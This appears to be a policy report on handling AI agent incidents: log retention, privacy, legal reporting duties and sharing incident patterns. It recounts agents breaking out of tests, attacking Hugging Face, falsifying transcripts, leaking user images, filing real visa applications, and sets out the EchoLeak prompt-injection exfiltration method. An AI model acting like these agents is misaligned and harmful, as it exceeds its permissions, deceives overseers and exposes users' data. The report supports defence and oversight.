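Even an otherwise sufficient retention period can run out during an investigation. Under a 30-day rule, transcripts from 26 June would have expired on 26 July, three days before METR's first visit. Transcripts of the attack itself would have expired between 10 and 12 August, before METR's last visit. Turning off automatic deletion at the start of an investigation prevents this.

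How long the victim keeps its logs matters too. Albanese said that OpenAI reported the break-in on 10 September, by email to a general government inbox. The break-in was 72 to 101 days old by then. If the portal had kept its access records for only 60 days, the Australian government would have had no records of its own to check against OpenAI's account.

Long retention also lets a company search its logs for a problem it has only just heard of. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that the incident prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search for similar behaviour by their own agents, and that all three found it. A company that started searching on 21 July could have looked back to 21 June if it kept logs for 30 days, to 21 January if it kept them for six months, or to July 2024 if it kept them for two years.

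These cases cannot establish the ideal retention period, because there are only three and all are incidents that companies found. If a company deleted the only record of an incident before anyone noticed it, the incident would not appear in a table like this, so the true delays may be longer.

Privacy exposure is easier to calculate. The imaginary operator with 10,000 runs a day would hold 300,000 runs under a 30-day rule, 1.83 million under a six-month rule and 7.3 million under a two-year rule. A thief who copied the whole log would get about 24 times as many runs under the two-year rule as under the 30-day one. The two-year log would have saved one more case in the table than the six-month log.

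The logs in these cases were the developers' internal records, mostly of tests and training, not customers' conversations. This makes keeping them for two years much easier to justify. An operator whose agents read customers' mailboxes should not adopt the same period just because it would have helped Anthropic.

### The 53 leaked images

However, internal records can contain customers' data. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included images that people had put into ChatGPT. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports 53 instances in which agents posted such images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, which makes the images hard to find, but anyone who has a link can open it.

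OpenAI had the images because it trains models on data from consumers who have not opted out. It excludes business data by default. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI removes metadata, names and contact details before training, which should make it hard to trace the material to a user. But a face or a letter in a photograph may still be enough to identify someone. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, and did not say when the agents had posted them.

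The agents leaked training data, but agents could leak an event log the same way if they can read it and reach the internet. A retention period would offer little protection after a leak. OpenAI could delete its own copies immediately, but it had to ask the hosting companies to remove the others, and Mills reports that some were still online at the time of the disclosure.

OpenAI's teams were finding previously unknown cases of misbehaviour by reading internal logs of the agents' actions. If OpenAI had deleted those logs to protect privacy, it might have found fewer leaks of private data. Keeping the logs, but keeping the images away from agents that could send them elsewhere, would have protected privacy better.

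### Removing and replacing names

Redaction removes sensitive details before the log stores them. It works best for passwords and keys, because an investigator only needs to know which key an agent used, and a label such as "payment key 3" is enough. Ordinary text is much harder to redact. Software can recognise a card number by its format, but it may miss a private remark about a sister's second round of treatment. Redaction can also remove evidence, such as the customer's message about the kettle.

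Pseudonymisation replaces each name with a code, so an investigator can follow one person through the log without knowing who it is. The operator keeps the list of names and codes separately. The GDPR still treats the pseudonymised log as personal data, because the list can be used to identify the people in it.

A badly chosen code is easy to reverse. Some operators, for example, use the hash of a phone number. A hash hides a long text well, but a UK mobile number has only nine digits after the initial 07, which allows a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in 100 seconds and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

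Even if the codes that replace names cannot be reversed, the rest of the record can identify a person. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Two years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied the same risk in film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. An agent's log usually contains far more about a person than eight film ratings, so an operator should never treat a pseudonymised log as anonymous.

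### Letting software read what people cannot

Encryption with split access divides control of the log so that no single party can read and use it freely. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems both use this approach. Anthropic's software scans the customer's data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff review it. In OpenAI's system, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

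This protects the content well from curious or careless employees of the developer. It works less well against a criminal customer, who will not investigate a warning about their own activity and may delete the evidence. OpenAI can still act on a severe signal, but its staff cannot check the software's judgment against the content. An innocent customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the private material that the system was meant to protect. Neither announcement includes measurements of how much misuse the software misses or how much its signals reveal about the content.

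An organization can also limit access to data without moving it. Anthropic says its staff cannot by default read the conversations it retains for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a separate log records each access. The protection depends on someone outside the group checking that log.

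Aggregate analysis gives people summaries instead of transcripts. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, a model first summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. Clio drops any group that contains too few people, then checks for descriptions that could identify someone. On about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, which is a measure of usefulness, not privacy. Anthropic assessed privacy largely by having a model rate Clio's output for private details, a weaker test than letting outsiders try to extract them.

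Clio's main safeguard is to leave out runs that don't belong to a large group, which is also its main limitation for incident work. If a single agent broke into a website, Clio might leave out that run. An operator can use a system like this to notice that hundreds of agents are struggling with the same tool, but still needs transcripts to find out why one of them did something harmful.

### Keeping different parts for different periods

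Tiered retention avoids choosing a single period for everything. The operator deletes the most private content first and keeps a bare outline of each run for longer. The online shop might use a schedule like this:

| Part of the log | Period |
|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Never stored; a label only |
| Full text of runs that only answered a question | 30 days |
| Full text of runs that paid, deleted or sent something | Six months |
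| Times, tools, amounts, approvals and coded names | Two years |
| Anything connected with an alert or complaint | Until someone closes the case |

Six months is a reasonable period for payments because card customers commonly have about four months to dispute one. The schedule's weakness is that the deleted text often shows what caused an incident. If someone questioned the kettle refund after eight months, the outline would show that employee 62 approved £264 and that the payment went through. The shop would know who took part but not who made the mistake, because the outline would not show that the customer had asked for a refund on the kettle alone or that the support agent had left this out.

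Scheduled deletion can also conflict with a tamper-evident log. If a hash chain includes the text of every event, deleting one text makes the chain fail its check, so a scheduled deletion looks like tampering. The operator can prevent this by putting only a hash of each text into the chain. It should add a random value to each text before hashing and store that value with the text. Once the operator deletes both, the chain still passes its check, and nobody can recover the text by guessing it and comparing hashes. The backup's locked storage needs the same deletion schedule, or the backup will keep text that the main log has deleted.

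### Keeping more after an alert

An operator can keep logs for a short time by default and extend the period for any run that a monitor flags. This limits the intrusion for most users, but it works only if the monitor flags the problem before the default period ends. For the incidents in the table above, a 30-day rule with extensions would have saved the older records only if somebody had acted on an early warning. OpenAI's internal team saw the message board in May and could have preserved the relevant transcripts by extending the period then. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed the January incident for months, so no alert would have triggered an extension.

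False alarms make this approach more intrusive than it looks. Suppose the imaginary operator keeps every run for 30 days and flagged runs for two years. If the monitor flags 1% of runs, the operator will eventually hold 73,000 flagged runs, compared with 300,000 runs in its ordinary log. If the monitor flags more than about 4.1% of runs (30 ÷ 730), the operator will eventually hold more flagged runs than it would hold in total under a plain 30-day rule, and most of them may be harmless.

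A person should therefore review each flagged run soon after the alert and return harmless ones to the normal retention schedule. Logs that an operator sets aside for an investigation or a lawsuit need the same review. Someone needs the authority to release them and a set date for deciding, because a log that nobody is responsible for deleting will probably be kept.

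## Deciding what must be reported to authorities

The law sometimes requires a company to tell a public authority what its agents did. The company has to work out whether the event was an incident or a near miss, which law applies, who must report, when the report is due and what it must contain. It should also know what the authority will do with the report, because that affects how candid the company can safely be.

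The fixed deadlines range from one day to about two weeks, so the first report is often due before the investigation is finished. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the break-in at the Australian health data portal and, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its own investigation first.

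### Incident or near miss?

This report has used "incident" for an event that led to harm and "near miss" for one that could have but did not. Authorities differ on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most official definitions, including the EU's, require actual harm, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused it. California's law mostly requires harm but also covers one kind of event that only raises the risk of a catastrophe.

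In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Under its definition, which does not depend on harm, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around the operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near miss" stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

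The definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send out private files, that is a cyberattack, but if the agent sends them without such an instruction, it may be a control incident. An operator can tell the two apart only if its log includes the email that the agent read.

The kettle refund can be used to test this definition. The shop lost £240, but the refund agent broke no control because it stayed within its permission and asked an employee before paying. If it had paid the £264 without asking, it would have broken a control, even if the shop had owed the customer the full amount. An official might still consider £264 too small to be "significant".

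### Which law applies, and to whom

Five legal duties matter most for incidents involving advanced models. The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable models.

| Law | Who must report | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
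| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
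| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |

(A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.)

Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. It will matter to operators as well as providers, because Article 26 of the Act requires operators of high-risk systems to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the authorities. The duty to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk already applies.

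A company that only runs agents on someone else's model has no reporting duty under the state laws. The online shop would have nothing to report under any of the five, but it should still check other laws and its contracts. For example, if its agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger, the GDPR would require the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

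Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, so they do little about slow discovery. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Most of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline could have shortened only the last part.

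### What to send, and who sees it

California requires a developer's initial report to include only the date of the event, a short description in plain language, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company can supply all of this before it knows the cause. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of the state government or to federal authorities.

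The EU's duty for models with systemic risk is more demanding because the developer must also report possible corrective measures. Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. This gives legal force to the advice to preserve evidence before making repairs.

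Maximum fines differ greatly by jurisdiction. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum for a first violation is the same, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue, so a fine alone may not persuade a company to disclose something embarrassing.

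Companies have some protection against publicity. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the AI Act requires EU authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

### The White House demand and the voluntary practices

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that their agents have broken out of a test. The White House demanded such reports anyway on 9 October 2026, when its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, stated that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The full statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, calls this process "not optional" but specifies no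 penalty. It also does not define an incident, so a company that wants to comply cannot tell whether a near miss counts.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting also began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

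NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day. Three of its ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance also advises companies to agree on criteria and severity scores before an incident, rehearse their reporting, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. It includes the definition missing from the task force's statement, but following it is voluntary.

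### Two cases near the threshold

The table below applies these rules to the attack on Hugging Face and to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications. Some of the rules came after the events, and for those the table shows how they would have applied.

| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable, according to state officials | Almost certainly not reportable |
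| New York's and Illinois's laws | Probably not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
| EU duty for systemic-risk models | Unclear, but OpenAI notified the authorities | Almost certainly not reportable |
| White House demand | Covered | Covered |
| Voluntary federal definition | Control incident | Probably a control incident |

The definition makes California officials' decision on the Hugging Face attack easy to understand. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack was far below that scale.

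The deception category comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is usually the first to judge this, and has an interest in concluding that the risk has not increased.

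It is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the attack. Fischer and Presta observe that it did not clearly cause any of the four kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. The office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is a good example of an authority using a report to ask further questions, but the investigation may also make other companies hesitate to report doubtful cases.

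In the visa incident, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed one incomplete application in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised.

Nobody was injured, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so the case falls well outside the state definitions. If the applications did no harm, it was a near miss as this report uses the term. Hoefer argues that it looks like a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model left its practice environment for a live government process. A company that recorded only harmful events would therefore miss one that it is asked to report under the guidance.

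The White House task force described these and other actions as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and rates the real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic's description fits the known facts better, because fraud normally requires an intention to deceive and the model seems to have been trying to finish an exercise. Settling this would require a log, which could show the failed page, the model's search for another one and any reasoning in between.

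Anthropic found the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, between one and two weeks later. The report would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one, if either had applied.

### Independent investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that current laws do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious failures, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI agreed.

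GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends more reliable ways to identify agents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have made the repairs they planned.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could find weak procedures, but they would not replace investigating an incident promptly, while staff still remember what they did and the logs still exist.

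Nobody could repeat an investigation as expensive as METR's for every near miss. GovAI's restriction to serious cases largely solves this problem, but somebody has to decide which cases are serious. The federal guidance lists severity scores as a subject for future work.

Another objection is that investigators might discover little new. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Thallam may be right about the missing barriers, but this argument does not explain why agents that recognised a limit went past it. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

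### Open models and ordinary agents

GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers, but the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, is more worried about everyone else. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for identifying risky models by the money and computing power spent on training them. The danger an agent poses also depends on how independently it works, where it runs and which tools it has. An older model with access to a company's bank account could do more financial damage than a much stronger one that can only answer questions.

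Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a particular problem for laws that apply only to developers. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer has no log of what it did and may never hear of an incident. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain.

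Requiring every operator to report incidents would be excessive, because the online shop could have to report a mistaken refund. It would also do little about deliberate misuse, since someone who releases a worm is unlikely to report it. Reports are more likely to come from the worm's victims and the companies that host infected machines. Basing the duty on what an agent can do, and exempting minor losses, would spare small operators most of the burden. Matias and Zhang also call for common reporting standards and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help operators that want to report but have no legal department.

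They also point out that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for successful results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Wider coverage would not solve this problem, and there is no reliable way to minimise it yet.

### Too many reports

A duty to report near misses could overwhelm the authority that receives them. Suppose the imaginary operator with 10,000 runs a day has a near miss in 0.1% of them:

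10,000 × 0.001 = 10 near misses a day

10 × 365 = 3,650 a year

If an official spent half an hour on each report, this one company's reports would take 1,825 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. Officials could easily miss the serious cases among the others.

But leaving out near misses would waste useful evidence. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for this. A workable compromise would require prompt individual reports of serious incidents and near misses, and a quarterly count of the rest with a few examples of each kind. The authority could ask for more details if the count rose sharply.

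Because the laws overlap, a single incident could lead to reports in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines. In November 2026 the White House task force called for clearer requirements with less duplication, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A shared form would save companies time even if the deadlines still differed.

### Reporting evidence against oneself

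A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer warns that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same information against the company. In the US, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies, so a company cannot rely on it to withhold a required report.

Reporting an incident can expose an organisation to prosecution, but it is hard to say how large that risk is. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. A candid report could change that, for instance by revealing that staff knew about a break-in and let it continue. In its guidance of 3 December 2026, the Justice Department promises to investigate and prosecute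 AI misconduct under existing law, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. A broad safe harbour could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting quickly. A narrower one could reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly, but leave victims free to sue and prosecutors free to use other evidence. Companies would still have much of the incentive to report, but reporting would not excuse them from paying for the damage.

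The White House task force has made a similar recommendation for cybersecurity, urging agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The proposal is mainly for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so it would probably help a victim such as Hugging Face more than a developer such as OpenAI.

Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to limit reporting. An investigator may need to know how a developer trained a model or which flaw an agent exploited, but publishing these details could help competitors or attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases because they had asked it to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A company can send the full account to an authority and publish a shorter version. The authority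 has to keep the full account secure, since a list of unrepaired flaws from many companies would be very valuable to a thief.

### Whether the lessons reach other operators

None of these regimes reliably sends lessons back to other operators. California comes closest, because its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may omit the details an operator needs to recognise the same problem. It may also contain very little, since Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the state's threshold so far.

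GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The federal guidance encourages companies to publish information and provides channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, but those reports do not automatically reach other companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

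The legal basis for sharing information about cyberattacks in the US was also uncertain. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) noted in November that the law behind it was due to expire in December.

For now, operators mostly depend on what other companies choose to publish and what journalists uncover. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

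## Preparing an incident for use by other operators

An operator that reads about another operator's incident in the news has to turn the news report into something its own monitor can use. The operator that had the incident can do this better because it has the log, but it has to decide how much of the log to share.

EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good worked example because Microsoft has fixed it. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May and mentions no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so it was a near miss.

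### What the public advisory gave

In June 2025 EchoLeak received an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. The entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence: "Ai command injection" in Copilot "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". It also classes the weakness as injection, lists the product as running only on the supplier's servers, and has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because its analysts did not count any effect on other systems or any alteration of data.

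Microsoft's customers needed little more than this entry because they had nothing to install. It was almost useless to a company running a different email agent, because it does not say that the attack arrived by email, what Copilot did next or how the data got out. In October 2025, a flaw in Word's version of Copilot received an entry with the same title and nearly the same one-sentence description, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows. A reader cannot tell from the two descriptions whether the attacks had anything in common.

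Ezell and colleagues could therefore identify the causes of EchoLeak only in general terms. Copilot's scaffold caught neither the malicious email nor the harmful output. The model either mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The difference matters to other operators because labelling each text with its author might prevent the first mistake but would do little about the second. Besides the logs and reasoning discussed earlier, Ezell and colleagues would want documentation of Copilot's defences and a history of the patch, which could show whether Microsoft had blocked the whole method of attack or only one version of it.

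### The forms an incident can take

The simplest way to share an incident is to write a narrative report of what happened. An indicator is a specific trace that others can search for, such as an account name, a web address or a stolen credential. A detection rule is a precise instruction for one kind of log, such as flagging any email summary that links to an unknown website. A behavioural pattern describes harmful behaviour in general terms, so that a monitor elsewhere can recognise new instances.

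A company can also share the evidence itself as a redacted transcript, or rebuild the incident as a test case that others run on their own agents. Finally, it can train and share a classifier, a model that sorts runs into suspicious and harmless ones.

| Form | What it can catch elsewhere | How quickly it goes stale | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative report | Whatever a reader recognises in their own system | Slowly; the explanation remains true after a repair | Company names, staff decisions, product design |
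| Indicator | The same attacker or stolen credential | Within hours, if the attacker switches to a new one | Usually little, unless it identifies a person |
| Detection rule | The same method, in systems with similar logs | At the next change to the product, log format or attack | What the sender monitors, and what it does not |
| Behavioural pattern | New versions of the behaviour, in other products | Slowly | Little, if it leaves out names and design details |
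| Redacted transcript | Nothing by itself, but others can write rules and patterns from it | Slowly as evidence | Private text, system prompts, tools |
| Test case | A weak defence, before anyone attacks it | As models learn to resist that version | A working attack |
| Trained classifier | Reworded versions of its training examples | As attackers and agents change, until someone retrains it | Possibly pieces of those examples |

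The third column is a judgement based on how easily an attacker or a software update can change what each form relies on. EchoLeak, for example, left no useful indicators, because there was no known attacker whose address others could block. A rule written for Copilot's specific flaw would have had little value by June, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May. Other operators needed a form that would work on products Microsoft did not make.

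A classifier takes the least work to adopt but is the hardest to check. An operator can read a pattern and notice that it doesn't suit its agents, but it can't read a classifier that way. A classifier's privacy risk is also less obvious than a transcript's. Ezell and colleagues point out that models can memorise sensitive training data and repeat it later, so sharing a classifier trained on customers' emails might expose some of them to every recipient.

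### Writing a pattern from EchoLeak

Willison's short account is more useful to a defender than the official entry because it explains the general method. An attacker gets instructions into the text an agent reads, the agent looks up private data, and the data leaves inside a web address. Willison had already seen this kind of attack in a dozen products. A system is vulnerable whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

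An ordinary email agent meets all three conditions every day, so a monitor that looked only for the combination would flag nearly every run. A usable pattern has to connect the events:

```
PATTERN: outside text leads an agent to send private data out

Operators can look for a single run in which the agent does three things in order. It first reads text written by someone outside the organisation, then reads private data that this person is not allowed to see. It then creates a link, image address, message or upload that points outside the organisation and contains some of that private data.

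Flag the run if the user did not ask for the data to go there.

Log fields needed:  author of each text; who may read each file;
                    full outgoing address; user's request
Harmless example:   a user asks the agent to send a supplier an order number
Evidence:           a flaw that researchers found, repaired in May 2025
```

The pattern isn't specific to Copilot or email, so it would also apply to an agent that reads a malicious calendar invitation and uploads a file. An operator can see immediately from the list of log fields whether it can use the pattern. If its log doesn't record who wrote each text, it can't check step 1. The recipient learns from the last line that the pattern is based on a single flaw, which is a reason to treat its first alerts with caution.

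Step 4 is the hardest to automate. A search for identical text would miss data that the agent had encoded or paraphrased. A language model could compare the meaning instead, but this costs more and adds errors of its own. The pattern would also miss an agent that followed hidden instructions to delete files, or one that copied private data into an internal folder the attacker could already open.

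An operator can also turn EchoLeak into a test by filling a practice mailbox with invented documents, putting a unique marker word in one of them, and adding an outside email written to make the agent reveal it. The agent fails if the marker appears in anything it tries to send out. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the agent may resist the old wording and still follow a reworded version. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has built similar exercises. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that simulate hidden-instruction attacks on a company's chatbot and let the user choose which model to test.

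### What a report on an agent should contain

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), including one from Microsoft's security response centre, about what a report should contain when someone attacks an agent. An ordinary vulnerability report describes a flaw in a particular version of a product. Everyone with that version has the flaw, and installing the patch removes it. An agent chooses its tools, data and helpers as it works, so the conditions for an incident may arise in a single run and never have occurred in testing, even though every component works as designed. A report on an agent therefore has to describe the run as well as the product.

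The table compares EchoLeak's public entry with what Pustozerova and colleagues would ask for.

| Field | In EchoLeak's CVE entry | In the proposed report |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Missing | Everything the model could read, including the malicious email |
| Trajectory | Missing | Each step from reading the email to releasing the data, with the model's reasoning |
| Memory | Missing | What Copilot read from its stored notes and what it changed in them |
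| Data provenance | Missing | The origin and version of each outside text and file |
| Autonomy | Only that the attack needed no action by the user | What Copilot could do without asking, and what it actually did without asking |
| Tools | Missing | Which tools Copilot could use, which it used, and with what inputs and results |
| Delegation and identity | Missing | Who started the task and whose permissions Copilot used |

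Memory should have its own field because an attacker can plant an instruction there weeks before it has any effect. Ezell and colleagues' earlier framework focused less on memory and trust between agents because it was not mainly about attacks.

Pustozerova and colleagues repeatedly ask for both what the design allowed and what happened. If an agent writes code that makes private data public, and a person reads and approves that code, the agent had little autonomy at the decisive moment, even if its settings would have let it publish the code alone. A report that gave only the settings would wrongly suggest that nobody had been involved.

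Their list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, which help to establish whose permissions it had. These need more care than the other items because a report with a working token in it would give every recipient the same access. The sender should replace each token with a label, as in a redacted log.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe the scheme as preliminary and do not settle which fields should be mandatory. Because a company that filled in every field would hand over most of its log, they separate what a company should record from what it should disclose.

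### Redacting an incident for others

An operator can share several versions of a report on the same incident. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the detail according to whether the report is for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident or for a court. For standard reports they prefer fixed categories to free text, with each category broad enough to contain many reports, so that nobody can identify a company. This protects the sender well but makes the reports a poor basis for detection. For example, the two Copilot flaws would look almost identical, much as they do in the CVE catalogue.

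Recipients who need to detect the problem should get more detail. Redaction is most useful to them when it replaces private text with a description of its role. In a transcript of an attack like EchoLeak, a file's name could become "private file A, not accessible to the email's sender", and the leaked sentence could become "text from private file A". A recipient could then trace the data from the file to the outgoing address without seeing the private text, whereas blacking out both the name and the sentence would hide that connection.

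The online shop could do the same with its mistaken refund by reducing the six records to a pattern in which a sub-agent receives a broader task than the customer requested and the approving employee sees only the total. This pattern doesn't identify the customer or employee or include a price, and it would make sense to a hotel or an airline.

Hidden instructions are harder to redact. If the sender removes them, recipients can see that the agent was misled but not how. A transcript that includes them contains an attack that may still work on other products, and an agent that analyses the transcript for the recipient could follow the instructions itself. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that write or analyse incident reports. A sender should therefore keep the instructions in a separate file, give them only to people who need them and mark them clearly as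 hostile.

### Where companies can share

The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies only when there is harm, so Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that it does not cover flaws such as EchoLeak unless they cause harm. Operators can share such flaws voluntarily through several channels.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all of them for safety or security. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing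 of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but gives no figures or examples. The agreement is not public, as an online forum comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how members enforce it. Microsoft signed it about two months before repairing EchoLeak, which seems to fit the first category. The Forum's updates don't name individual cases, so it is unclear whether Microsoft told the other five. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but a company that only runs agents has no obvious way to take part.

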